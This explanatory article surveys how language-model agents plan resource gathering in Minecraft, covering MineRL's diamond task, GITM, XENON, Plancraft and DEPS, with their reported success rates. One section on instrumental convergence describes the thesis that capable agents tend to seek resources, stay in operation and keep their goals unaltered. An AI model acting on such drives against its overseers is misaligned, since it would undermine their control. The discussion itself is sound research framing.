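# Language-model agents in Minecraft and explicitly planned resource gathering

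## What Minecraft asks of an agent, and two ways to build one

Minecraft is a sandbox video game in which players explore a world of cubic blocks, break the blocks to collect materials, and turn the materials into tools and buildings. There is an optional ending, which involves killing a dragon. AI researchers test programs in Minecraft because even a modest goal takes many steps in the right order, in a landscape the program has never seen. Since 2023, many of these programs have been language-model agents, in which a language model (a network trained on text, like those behind chatbots) repeatedly reads the state of the game and decides what to do next. These agents gather wood, stone and iron by writing out the materials the goal requires and then collecting them.

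### The rules of survival mode

In survival mode, a player starts in a newly generated world with an empty inventory, the slots that hold whatever the character carries. The player has to find or make everything they need. Players get hungry over time, monsters appear in the dark, and a player who dies drops their items and has five minutes to retrieve them before they disappear.

The player starts with trees, since bare hands can break them. One log makes four planks, and four planks make a crafting table, a block with a larger grid for bigger recipes. Most tools require that table. A pickaxe, which breaks rock and ore, takes two sticks and three units of some material, according to the pickaxe page of a player-written wiki on Fandom. The material determines what the pickaxe can harvest. A wooden pickaxe can harvest stone, a stone one can harvest iron ore, and diamond requires iron or better.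 Iron ore must also be smelted into ingots in a furnace, which takes fuel and time.

A player can mine iron ore with a wooden pickaxe, but this destroys the ore and yields nothing. Fandom's *Iron ore* lists the time as 7.5 seconds, against 1.15 with a stone pickaxe. No message appears, so an agent that does not already know the pickaxe rule has to infer it from the missing item.

Researchers call the resulting order of items the technology tree. To mine a first diamond, the player needs three pickaxes (wood, stone and iron), which take six sticks in total. Sticks are made four at a time, so the player turns four planks into eight sticks. The crafting table takes another four planks and the wooden pickaxe three, for a total of eleven planks, which requires three logs. The furnace takes eight blocks of stone and the stone pickaxe three. With three pieces of iron ore and a little fuel, the player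 can then make the iron pickaxe and mine a diamond if they find one.

### ObtainDiamond

The standard test of all this is a task called ObtainDiamond. It belongs to MineRL, a research platform that lets a program play Minecraft and that comes with recordings of human play for the program to learn from. From 2019 MineRL's organisers ran yearly contests on the task, and Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, set out the rules of the third. The agent starts at a random place in a random world. It receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels from the character's point of view, along with the contents of its inventory, and picks an action 20 times a second. The episode ends when it has a diamond, when it dies, or after 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes. Along the way it collects reward, a number that the environment hands out for progress, once for each item on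 the path:

| Item | What the player needs for it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | bare hands | 1 |
| Planks | a log | 2 |
| Stick | planks | 4 |
| Crafting table | 4 planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 3 planks, 2 sticks, crafting table | 8 |
| Stone | wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | 8 stone, crafting table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | 3 stone, 2 sticks, crafting table | 32 |
| Iron ore | stone pickaxe | 64 |
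| Iron ingot | iron ore, furnace, fuel | 128 |
| Iron pickaxe | 3 ingots, 2 sticks, crafting table | 256 |
| Diamond | iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

The reward for the diamond is almost twice the total for all the rows above it. An untrained agent will never earn it, because it can only act at random, and random play tends to stall on the first row, the log. Breaking a log takes about three seconds of continuous hitting, which *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) counts as 60 consecutive attack actions for a player already facing the tree. If the agent has an even chance of attacking at each step, the probability of 60 attacks in a row is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or roughly one in a billion billion. At 20 steps a second, the average wait for such a run is about 3.7 billion years.

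Easier controls shorten that wait, but the agent must still complete the rest of the table. Each row depends on others, the agent gets no reward on nearly all of the 18,000 steps, and a memorised route is useless because the next world is different. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) reports that diamonds are also two to ten times rarer than other ores, yet describes the task as rather easy for humans.

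The contest results show how difficult this is. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) reports that no team obtained a diamond in 2019. In 2021 the organisers ran a strict track, which banned hand-written behaviour and allowed eight million steps of training, about 111 hours of play. Its winner averaged 76.97 points, while an agent that reliably made a furnace and a stone pickaxe but got no further would have scored 99. A second track, for newcomers, allowed almost any method, and its entrants produced the contest's first diamonds. That track's winning team designed twenty useful actions by hand, trained for about 2.5 billion frames (around four years of continuous play) and got a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes.

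That was the state of the art five years ago. Getting a diamond is no longer very hard for the strongest general-purpose models. In *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a memory made of searchable files, and the model obtained a diamond from scratch in every trial.

### Learning from reward, or writing a plan

One way to build a gathering agent is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a neural network to choose an action from each image it receives. The network plays badly at first. Whenever it receives a reward, the training algorithm changes its weights, the numbers that determine which action follows which image, to make the actions leading up to the reward more likely. Usually the algorithm tries to raise the discounted sum of all future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number slightly below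 one that makes distant rewards count for less. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets γ at 0.997 for Dreamer, the first agent to collect diamonds from scratch with no human data. At that setting, a reward a thousand steps away counts for about five percent as much as an immediate one. A diamond lies many thousands of steps from the start, so the agent's early learning comes mostly from the small rewards for logs and planks.

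The other way splits the agent in two. A planner, in this case a language model, breaks the task into sub-goals g₁ to g_K. A controller, which may be a hand-written script or a trained network, carries out one sub-goal at a time, picking each action from the current state and sub-goal. *Describe, Explain, Plan and Select* (DEPS; Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) puts the minimum for obtaining a diamond at 13 sub-goals in the proper order. The language model needs no training in the game because its training text included the recipes. People add a scaffold of prompts, tools, memory and checks around the model, and these scaffolds differ a good deal among the four best-known early systems, GITM, DEPS, Voyager and JARVIS-1.

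Planned gathering means collecting a resource because a written plan lists it as needed for the current goal. In a sample plan for a wooden axe from Wang and colleagues' work on DEPS, the agent mines three logs, then makes twelve planks, four sticks, a crafting table and finally the axe. It needs three logs because the sticks, table and axe use nine planks in total, and two logs yield only eight. If the goal were a crafting table alone, one log would be enough.

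Reward-trained gathering means collecting a resource because past reward strengthened that behaviour in the model's weights. For example, a network that earns a point for its first log in each of many thousands of games learns to walk toward trees when a game starts, because doing so often came before the reward. It has no list of items to gather, and it need not represent an axe or a pickaxe.

Real agents mix the two approaches. The controller in DEPS is a trained network, though it learned by imitating recorded play rather than from reward. VPT learned to imitate human players from online video before it was trained with reward. The approaches differ in why the agent sets out for the tree, however it learned to chop.

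### Pixels or commands

Agents also differ in what they see and what they can do, and this affects their scores more than almost anything else. Like a human player, VPT sees the screen, moves a mouse and presses keys 20 times a second, and crafts by dragging items into the right slots of a menu. The MineRL contests made crafting a little easier by letting agents do it with a single action once they had the materials.

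Mineflayer is an open-source JavaScript library for Minecraft bots, and an agent that uses it writes short programs instead of pressing keys. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes programs that can read the player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and can order basic actions such as walking to a point, digging, crafting or attacking. One program might send the player to a set of coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks. In the paper's run, the median program lasted 33.5 seconds, during which a keyboard agent makes about 670 separate decisions. The four agents had to decide what the player should do next, because Mineflayer does not. But Mineflayer reports blocks behind solid rock, which no human player can see, and a plugin finds the path to them. A Mineflayer agent can therefore locate a diamond ten blocks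 inside a hillside from a list of blocks, while a pixel agent sees only the rock in front of it.

MineDojo, the third platform common in this research, is an open-source framework that combines Minecraft with large collections of video, text and web knowledge. Voyager runs on MineDojo and moves its character through Mineflayer. DEPS was tested on MineDojo, MineRL and a text-only simulator, each with a different version of Minecraft and somewhat different items and rules.

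Success rates from different set-ups do not belong in one ranking. Voyager made a diamond tool in one run out of three, and the 2021 contest winner found a diamond in 21 episodes out of 100, but these results do not show which was the better miner. Voyager had up to 160 rounds of prompting and acted through a software library, while the contest agent had 15 minutes on the game's clock and worked from a tiny image. Making a diamond tool is also a later goal than finding a diamond. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) declined to compare their agent with pixel agents because the comparison would not be "apple-to-apple".

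The services supplied to an agent can greatly affect its results. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), reports a controlled study of the dungeon game NetHack in which a supplied library of coded skills nearly tripled how far agents got, compared with primitive actions. It also reports that the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four game benchmarks fell by 34.5 points, to 17.6, when the game no longer paused while the model was thinking. The survey recommends stating which services each agent received whenever results are compared. A high success rate through Mineflayer is good evidence of planning and programming, but almost no evidence of vision or motor skill. This is an advantage for studying how an agent decides what to gather, because failures are less likely to come from poor motor control.

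### Why resources interest safety researchers

Resource gathering in Minecraft is relevant to people who study the risks of advanced AI. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different goals would all find certain things useful. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains this idea, called instrumental convergence. An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps with another goal. Some instrumental goals help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", in Bostrom's words. The usual examples are acquiring resources, staying in operation, keeping one's goals unaltered, and gaining information. If the thesis is right, one can predict that a capable agent will seek resources even if one doesn't know its final goal,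 although philosophers disagree about how much the thesis predicts. Minecraft has a small and harmless version of this pattern, since an agent sent for a diamond, a bed or a boat starts by gathering wood.

The argument assumes an agent that reasons from ends to means, but an agent might also gather wood because reward made gathering a habit. The two look the same while the agent is chopping a tree, but they should differ once it no longer needs wood. An agent working from the axe plan has no use for a fourth log, whereas one chopping out of habit might carry on to thirty, or start chopping when the goal is a bucket of water. It is harder to tell which explanation applies to today's frontier models, because developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models too. Such a model can write a sensible plan and still have habits learned through reward, so the written plan may not be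 the whole reason for what it collects.

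## Working out what to gather: recursive decomposition in GITM

Of the four early systems, *Ghost in the Minecraft* (GITM; Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) goes most directly from a goal to a list of things to gather, because it takes the list from the game's own recipes. The agent has three parts. A decomposer breaks the goal into a tree of smaller goals, a planner writes a list of actions for each one, and an interface carries out the actions in the game. The decomposer and the planner are both prompts to GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model with no special training in Minecraft. The interface is a set of hand-written scripts.

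### Five fields and a tree

GITM represents every goal with five fields. "Object" is the item, and "count" is how many the agent needs. "Material" lists the ingredients, which crafting uses up, and "tool" gives the equipment, which the agent keeps. "Info" holds a note of up to three sentences. A wooden pickaxe, for example, needs three planks and two sticks as material and a crafting table as the tool. Iron ore has no material because the agent mines it. Its tool is a stone pickaxe, and its info field includes a warning that a wooden pickaxe yields nothing.

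The model fills in these fields from text that GITM looks up. Zhu and colleagues collected MineDojo's crafting and smelting recipes and added paragraphs from a Minecraft wiki on how to obtain each item. GITM converts each goal into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses it to find the most relevant passages. It then prompts the model to work from those passages and not purely from what it learned in training.

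The prompt also tells the model to name only the most basic tool that works. A diamond pickaxe can mine iron ore too, but if the model listed one, the tree would never end. Making a diamond pickaxe requires diamonds, mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe, and making an iron pickaxe requires iron ore.

GITM then treats each material and tool as its own goal and fills in the five fields again, continuing until it reaches items that need nothing, such as logs. It turns the resulting tree into a sequence using post-order traversal, which visits each item only after everything beneath it. Logs therefore come first and the original goal last, and the agent should have the ingredients for each item by the time it gets there.

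### An iron pickaxe from nothing

The path to an iron pickaxe is the ObtainDiamond path without its last step, so the recipes are the same. When the agent mines stone, it collects cobblestone.

The table tracks every unit of the three logs, eleven cobblestone and three iron ore. A strict traversal would send the agent for stone twice, first for the pickaxe and later for the furnace, but the totals would be the same.

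| Step | Planks | Sticks | Cobblestone | Iron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 logs into planks | +12 | | | |
| Make a crafting table | −4 | | | |
| Make sticks | −2 | +4 | | |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | −3 | −2 | | |
| Mine stone | | | +11 | |
| Make a stone pickaxe | | −2 | −3 | |
| Make a furnace | | | −8 | |
| Mine and smelt iron ore | | | | +3 |
| Make more sticks | −2 | +4 | | |
| Make the iron pickaxe | | −2 | | −3 |
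| Left over | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Three logs are enough only if the agent keeps track of what it already has. The full tree lists the wooden pickaxe twice and the crafting table five times, because five branches need a table. An agent that rebuilt each tool every time it appeared would use 34 planks, or nine logs. GITM's planner receives the current inventory with its instructions, so it can skip crafting a table the agent already has.

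The count leaves out fuel. In the ordinary game, one plank smelts one and a half items and one piece of coal smelts eight, so three ingots take two planks or one piece of coal. The agent has only one plank to spare, so it needs a fourth log unless it finds coal or burns its spare sticks and the old wooden pickaxe. Research platforms have their own rules. In MineRL, according to a reply in the AIcrowd forum thread *how to use furnace to nearbysmelt coal*, an agent needs iron ore and coal in its inventory and then gets the ingot immediately. GITM's goal format has no field for fuel, so fuel enters the tree only if the recipe text lists it as a material. Otherwise the agent would learn that it needed fuel when the smelting failed.

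The recipes determine how much the agent must gather. An iron shovel takes one ingot, so the agent would need one iron ore and the same wood and stone as before. Two iron pickaxes take six ore but still only three logs and eleven cobblestone, because the two spare sticks make the second handle. An anvil takes 31 ingots, so the agent would need 31 ore.

The agent may still end up carrying more than the plan lists. To look for ore, GITM digs down and tunnels through the rock, which leaves cobblestone that it can pick up. A full inventory is therefore weak evidence of what an agent set out to collect.

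An agent that does not know a recipe cannot calculate exactly how much to gather. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, built XENON, an agent that learns recipes by trial and error and finds out only whether each attempt succeeded. When it repeatedly fails to make an item, XENON tries the ingredients of items with similar names, asking for two of each, then four, then six. After that, it asks for eight of every resource it has ever used in crafting. XENON plans its gathering just as GITM does, but because it is uncertain about the recipe, it can collect many times what the goal requires.

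### Actions, feedback and memory

A sub-goal such as "obtain three iron ore" is still too vague for a script to carry out, so GITM's planner breaks it into actions of nine kinds: equip, explore, approach, mine or attack, dig down, go up, build, craft or smelt, and apply (for example, using a bucket on water). Zhu and colleagues chose these by asking GPT-3.5 Turbo to break 3,141 MineDojo tasks into steps, then keeping the common steps and merging similar ones. For the iron ore, a sensible plan would be to equip the stone pickaxe, dig down to a level where iron is common, explore until ore is in view, approach it and mine it.

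After each action, the planner receives a message stating whether the action worked, what is in the inventory, and where the agent is. If an action fails, the script stops and the message includes the reason, such as a missing tool. The planner then has to explain the failure and write a new plan from that point. DEPS develops this kind of repair further.

When the agent reaches a sub-goal, GITM also stores the list of actions that worked in memory and gives it to the planner as a reference the next time the same sub-goal comes up. After five successes, the language model summarises the five lists into one. It is prompted to remove irrelevant steps and restore steps that a run skipped through luck. For example, a run that started next to a tree would have no "explore" step, and the summary should put one back.

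GITM built this memory by practicing each sub-goal separately, with the necessary materials and tools already supplied, until it had succeeded five times. The model's weights never changed, and everything GITM learned is text that a person could read and edit.

### What each part added

Zhu and colleagues tested GITM's parts on ObtainDiamond by adding them one at a time and playing 40 games with each version. Each game was limited to 12,000 steps, or ten minutes. The versions with decomposition could query the model up to 30 times per sub-goal.

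| What the planner had | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted actions only | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| and goal decomposition | 67.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| and feedback | 77.5% | 20% | 5% |
| and wiki and recipe text | 100% | 57.5% | 35% |
| and memory | 100% | 95% | 67.5% |

Decomposition had a large effect on the early items and none on the diamond. Splitting the goal into parts helps an agent do things in the right order, but an agent that does not know where diamonds are will rarely find one in ten minutes. The wiki text gives their location as levels 10 to 12, and adding it raised the number of successful games from 2 to 14 out of 40.

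Memory further raised the number of games in which the agent found a diamond, from 14 to 27, mostly by helping it reach an iron pickaxe more often. Without memory, the agent reached the pickaxe in 23 games and found a diamond in 14 of them (61 percent). With memory, it reached the pickaxe in 38 games and found a diamond in 27 (71 percent).

Forty games is a small sample, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, from about 52 to 80 percent for the final version and from about 22 to 50 percent for the version without memory. The experiment also added the parts in one fixed order, so it did not measure how memory would affect an agent without the wiki text.

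In a second experiment, GITM tried to obtain each of 262 items found in the Overworld, the game's main region. The researchers left out items that a player can get only by trading with villagers, opening treasure chests, finding special structures or using a tool with a particular enchantment. They removed the limits on time and queries and played at least 20 games per item, increasing this to 200 for items that GITM had obtained no more than once. GITM obtained every item at least once. It obtained many basic items every time, but rabbit stew only once in 200 games.

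The low scores have at least two causes. Some items, such as melons and pumpkins, exist only in certain landscapes, and GITM got a melon in 10 percent of games and a pumpkin in 15 percent. Others take a lot of material. GITM made an iron block, which takes nine ingots, in 55 percent of games, but an anvil, which takes 31, in 4 percent. The tree for an anvil is barely more complicated than the one for an iron block, but the agent has to survive and keep finding ore for much longer.

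### How much of this was the language model?

People arguably did most of the work in GITM. The system takes no input from the screen. It receives the character's location and a scan of the surroundings from simulated LiDAR, which sends out a ray every five degrees and reports what each ray hits. It also gets a three-dimensional map of the blocks within ten units, which it uses only for finding paths. The scripts search the land in squares of 20 by 20 blocks and use A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, to reach what they find. Crafting takes a single call to the simulator. The researchers also set the character's block-breaking speed to 100, as in the Dreamer experiments, which removes most of the three seconds it normally takes to break a log.

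The scripted actions were necessary. When Zhu and colleagues removed them and had the language model output key presses and mouse movements instead, it never made even a crafting table, with or without decomposition. The model had no view of the game, so it had no chance of succeeding, but the result confirms that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have played by itself.

However, the scripts were not enough either, since the agent had the same scripts in all five versions in the table above and its diamond success still ranged from 0 to 67.5 percent. The gains came from the tree, the messages, the wiki and the stored plans, which are all text. This weakens the objection about the scripts but not the one about the wiki, because people wrote the wiki too. GITM is good evidence that a language model can use written knowledge about a world to decide what to gather there, but weak evidence that it could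 have worked out the technology tree unaided.

The experiments with XENON separate these factors better. Lee and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, as the planner and STEVE-1, a trained network that follows short text instructions, as the controller. They tested 67 goal items in MineRL. XENON obtained the goal in 79 percent of attempts on average when given the true recipes, but in only 54 percent when it had to use recipes it had learned over 400 practice episodes. For items that use redstone, the game's material for electrical circuits, success fell from 75 percent to zero because XENON had learned none of those recipes.

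XENON had failed to learn the redstone recipes because its controller, STEVE-1, could not collect the large quantities that XENON requires when a recipe is uncertain. With hand-written Mineflayer scripts as the controller, it learned five of the six. A weak controller can therefore limit what an agent learns as well as what it does, since an agent that learns by trying things must be able to carry them out.

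Success also depends on how the agent uses the language model. Lee and colleagues also ran an earlier agent, Optimus-1, with the same small model and the true recipes, and it succeeded 34 percent of the time. Optimus-1 asked the model to write a whole plan from one long prompt, and the model chose wrong actions or left out items listed in the prompt. XENON asks for one action at a time and reuses actions that have worked before.

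The same study found that the small model corrected its own mistakes poorly. It began with a faulty set of recipes, including items that do not exist. After revising them following each failure, it had about 40 percent right, no better than an agent that never revised anything. Its revisions still gave no significant advantage when the game's rules were changed so that the recipes no longer matched what it had read. XENON, which uses ordinary code to update the recipes, stayed at about 97 percent in that test, with a perfect controller. A larger model would know more of the recipes to begin with, but this result suggests that the designers of GITM were right to keep its recipes outside the model.

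### Plancraft: recipes without the landscape

A program with the full list of recipes can build the tree by recursion, without a language model. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) compares the two approaches using a test that consists only of Minecraft's crafting screen.

Each Plancraft task gives the agent an inventory and an item to make, such as a green bed. The agent doesn't have to gather anything or avoid monsters, and smelting needs no fuel. The inventory also includes 4, 8 or 16 distractor items. The agent can move items between slots or smelt them, and has 30 steps. Crafting is harder than in GITM because the agent has to put each ingredient in the right square of a three-by-three grid. Plancraft makes 17 percent of the tasks impossible by removing an essential material.

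The hand-coded planner searches through the recipes that lead to the target and returns the shortest sequence it finds. It plans one recipe at a time, so it can miss a shortcut that serves two recipes at once. Its success rate on the solvable tasks is 100 percent because Dagan and colleagues discarded any task that it could not solve within 30 steps.

The language models did much worse. The researchers gave them extra tools in stages: "think", which lets a model write out its reasoning; "search", which returns the correct recipe for an item; and "impossible", which ends the task. The table gives the percentage of solvable tasks that each model completed. The last column gives the F1 score for recognising impossible tasks, from 0 to 1. It falls when a model misses an impossible task or gives up on a solvable one.

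| Model | Move and smelt only | With think | With search too | With impossible too | F1 for impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 26 | 67 | 65 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12 | 20 | 52 | 48 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 27 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 10 | 23 | 20 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 6 | 22 | 12 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the planner's solutions | 40 | 39 | 41 | 41 | 0.00 |

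As in GITM, looking up recipes made a great difference. Llama 3.3 70B's success rate rose from 26 to 67 percent once it could search. Even then, it completed only 31 percent of the hard tasks, which tend to need more items and more recipes in a row. A model that has the correct recipe for each item may still fail to chain several recipes together. GITM avoids this problem by having ordinary code build the tree while the model fills in one item at a time.

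Plancraft's impossible tasks test whether an agent can recognize when to stop, which GITM's experiments do not. An agent in the open game can go and gather a missing ingredient, but in Plancraft it should give up, and one that cannot tell will keep trying until it runs out of steps. The models tended instead to give up too soon. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B looked up the recipe for a glazed tile, had the one ingredient it needed, and still declared the task impossible. The version trained on the planner's solutions never gave up, since those solutions contained only moving and smelting.

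These were small and medium-sized models, and none was the strongest of its time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, later gave 100 Plancraft tasks to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working alone, the models completed 56.8 percent of the tasks on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the mix of models was different and each agent had at most ten rounds.

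That study mainly compared single agents with teams, and on Plancraft every kind of team did worse, averaging between 17.0 and 34.6 percent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the grid and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting among three agents, although the lookup was instant and all three could already see the inventory. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total computation budget, so the teams used part of theirs on messages about a three-step job.

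## Repairing plans and choosing the nearest resource: DEPS

GITM looks up recipes, so it can begin with a correct list of ingredients. DEPS, from February 2023, has no recipe library. Its language model writes the plan from what it learned in training, and because the first version is often wrong, the agent relies on repairing it. DEPS repeats the four steps in its name (describe, explain, plan and select) until it has the item or runs out of time.

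### The repair loop

DEPS writes a plan as a short program in which each line names a sub-goal and the materials and tool it needs. A trained controller carries out the lines in order. When a line fails, the agent follows the steps below, where s is the game state, t is the time, and "~" means the agent samples the result from a probability distribution.

| Job | Equation | What happens |
|---|---|---|
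| Describe | dₜ = describe(sₜ₋₁) | A program turns the game's data on the inventory and surroundings into text |
| Explain | eₜ = explain(dₜ) | The language model writes down why the step failed |
| Extend the prompt | pₜ = pₜ₋₁ + dₜ + eₜ | The agent adds both texts to the end of the old prompt |
| Plan | Pₜ = plan(pₜ) | The language model writes a new plan |
| Select | gₜ ~ select(Pₜ, sₜ₋₁) | The selector picks the next sub-goal |
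| Act | aₜ ~ π(sₜ₋₁, gₜ) | The controller picks an action |

The prompt grows with every round because the old descriptions and explanations stay in it. After seven or eight rounds, it reached the length limit of Codex, the OpenAI model that wrote the Minecraft plans.

The description includes which step failed and what the agent is carrying, but not why the step failed. GITM's scripts return the reason along with the failure, whereas in DEPS the language model has to supply it from memory. A few examples in the prompt help by revealing part of the technology tree. One includes the fact that iron ore needs a stone pickaxe. In another, the first plan for a stone sword has the agent mine cobblestone without a tool, and the corrected plan has it make a wooden pickaxe first.

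### Seven repairs on the way to a diamond

Wang and colleagues print the full log of a run in which the agent obtained a diamond. The agent's first plan had eight steps and went straight from a stone pickaxe to the diamond, and it needed seven repairs before the agent succeeded.

| Step that failed | The model's explanation | Change in the next plan |
|---|---|---|
| Craft a stone pickaxe | Needs 3 cobblestone, has 2 | Mine 1 more |
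| Mine the diamond with the stone pickaxe | Needs an iron pickaxe | Mine 1 iron ore, smelt it, craft the iron pickaxe |
| Smelt the ore | Needs a furnace | Craft a furnace |
| Craft the furnace | Needs 8 cobblestone, has 6 | Mine cobblestone up to 8 |
| Craft the furnace | Needs a crafting table | Name the crafting table as the tool |
| Craft the iron pickaxe | Needs 3 ingots, has 1 | Mine and smelt 2 more ore |
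| Craft the iron pickaxe | Needs 2 sticks, has none | Turn 1 plank into 2 sticks |

Four of these failures are arithmetic errors. The first plan called for mining two cobblestone and then using three on the next line, and a later plan called for smelting one ingot and then using three. A few lines of ordinary code could have caught these errors before the agent moved, which is the advantage of GITM's recipe tree. The other three failures came from facts about the game that the plan had left out.

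The fifth explanation was that a crafting table was missing, but the inventory listed one. The repair still worked because the new plan only had to specify the table as a tool.

DEPS therefore tends to gather too little and go back for the rest, whereas XENON gathers too much when it is unsure of a recipe. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent with too few materials can't finish the step, and one that gathers too many may run out of time. The log also lists items that weren't in any plan. By the time it had its first iron ore, the agent was carrying 64 stone and 20 dirt, presumably from digging.

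### Which goal is nearest

A correct plan can still be a bad one for the agent's location. Wang and colleagues give the example of obtaining a bed, which takes wool to craft. The quickest way to get wool is from a sheep, and a village may have a finished bed to take. In their example, no sheep or village is within three minutes' reach, so the agent should kill a spider and craft wool from its string.

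The selector makes this choice. It looks at the goals in the plan that the agent could start right now and predicts how many steps each would take. It then turns the predictions into probabilities with a softmax, a standard formula that makes any set of scores add up to one:

p(g) = exp(−μ(g, s)) / Σ exp(−μ(g′, s))

Here μ(g, s) is the predicted number of steps to finish goal g from state s, and the sum runs over every available goal g′. The minus sign gives goals that take fewer steps a higher probability. If μ counts single game steps, the agent is about 150 times as likely to choose a goal that is five steps (a quarter of a second) closer, so it almost always takes the nearest one.

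The predictions come from a neural network trained on recorded play. For each time t in a recording, the correct prediction is h = T − t, where T is the time at which the player completed the goal. Wang and colleagues chose this over a model such as CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a caption, because an oak tree across a canyon matches "chop a tree" very well but takes a long time to reach.

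The selector chooses between alternatives and decides which goal to pursue first. If the plan calls for wood, the agent can cut acacia in a savanna, where there are no oaks. If it needs both coal and iron ore, it can start with whichever it meets first. However, the selector chooses only among goals in the plan, so if the language model never lists the spider, the agent will keep looking for sheep.

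In a separate test, the agent had two, three or four goals it could complete in any order. The selector raised the success rate by 22.3, 29.2 and 32.6 percentage points respectively, compared with a fixed order. It also beat CLIP and a version of CLIP trained on Minecraft videos.

### What repair and selection achieved

The main test used 71 Minecraft tasks with 30 runs each, though the eight groups in the results add up to 69 tasks. Every run started in a random place with an empty inventory and lasted between 2.5 and 10 minutes of game time. Wang and colleagues also adapted five other language-model planners to Minecraft and gave them the same controller. The best of these was Code as Policies, which writes its plan as a program that checks the inventory as it runs.

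The table gives success rates in percent. The last column comes from a text-only version of the game.

| Task group | Code as Policies | DEPS without selector | DEPS | DEPS, text-only game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic wooden items | 60.1 | 75.7 | 79.8 | 100 |
| Simple tools | 60.1 | 66.1 | 79.5 | 90 |
| Hunting and food | 8.7 | 45.7 | 62.4 | 80 |
| Digging down | 20.3 | 43.4 | 53.3 | 56.3 |
| Equipment | 2.8 | 15.9 | 29.2 | 64.7 |
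| Complex tools | 0.6 | 5.7 | 13.8 | 57.1 |
| Iron stage | 0.6 | 4.6 | 12.6 | 69.6 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.5 | 0.59 | 50 |
| Average | 25.77 | 39.36 | 48.56 | |

About 60 percent of the gain over Code as Policies came from the repair loop and the rest from the selector. The selector mattered most on the iron-stage tasks, where it multiplied success by 2.7. Those tasks have many sub-goals and a short time limit, so unnecessary walking uses up time the agent needs to finish.

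The agent also succeeded more often when it could replan more times. It completed 28.6 percent of the basic tasks with no replanning, 50.6 percent with one round and 79.8 percent with five, and further rounds brought no improvement. On the iron-stage tasks, its success rate was still 2.9 percent after five rounds and reached 12.6 percent only when it could replan until its prompt was full. Its success rate for diamonds was zero through five rounds and 0.59 percent when it could replan until its prompt was full. The 0.59 percent figure must come from more than 30 runs, since a single success in 30 would be 3.3 percent.

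These results do not separate the benefit of explaining a failure from the benefit of trying again. The two are easier to tell apart in an experiment in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. A planner that never revised its plan completed 10 percent of the chores. Replanning raised this to 52 percent, and adding descriptions and explanations raised it to 76 percent. The test covered only ten chores, each tried five times. On a simulated robot arm whose tasks took only a few steps, the full loop and a single plan both scored 80 percent.

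### Planning failures and control failures

An agent can fail because its plan is wrong or because its controller can't carry out a good plan. The text-only game separates these causes. It keeps Minecraft's recipes and mining rules but has no landscape, so the agent needs no controller.

DEPS obtained a diamond in 50 percent of runs in that game, compared with 0.59 percent in the real one. In a second test, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with an "oracle" controller, which carries out instructions perfectly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the controller was the main bottleneck.

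The controller's own scores show why. Wang and colleagues measured how often it completed each skill within a set time:

| Skill | Success | Time limit (game time) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 1 oak log | 39% | 30 seconds |
| Mine 1 cobblestone | 95% | 30 seconds |
| Mine 1 iron ore | 40% | 2.5 minutes |
| Mine 3 iron ore | 16% | 2.5 minutes |
| Craft an item at a crafting table | 90% | 30 seconds |
| Smelt an item | 80% | 30 seconds |
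| Mine 1 diamond with an iron pickaxe | 35% | 10 minutes |

With a perfect plan and one try at each step, the agent needs a log, cobblestone, three iron ore, one round of smelting, four items from the crafting table and the diamond. Multiplying the success rates gives 0.39 × 0.95 × 0.16 × 0.80 × 0.90⁴ × 0.35, or about 1.1 percent. This rough estimate ignores second attempts, which would raise the figure, and the ten-minute limit on the whole game, which would lower it. It is still close enough to 0.59 percent to suggest that even a perfect plan would not have got this agent many diamonds.

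Some failures came from planning rather than control. Half the diamond runs failed even in the text-only game, because of bad plans. The digging tasks are a clearer case, since DEPS scored 56.3 percent on them in the text-only game and 53.3 percent in the game with a landscape. Most of those failures were probably bad plans too. Small differences between scores in the two games mean little, though, because the games' recipes differ slightly.

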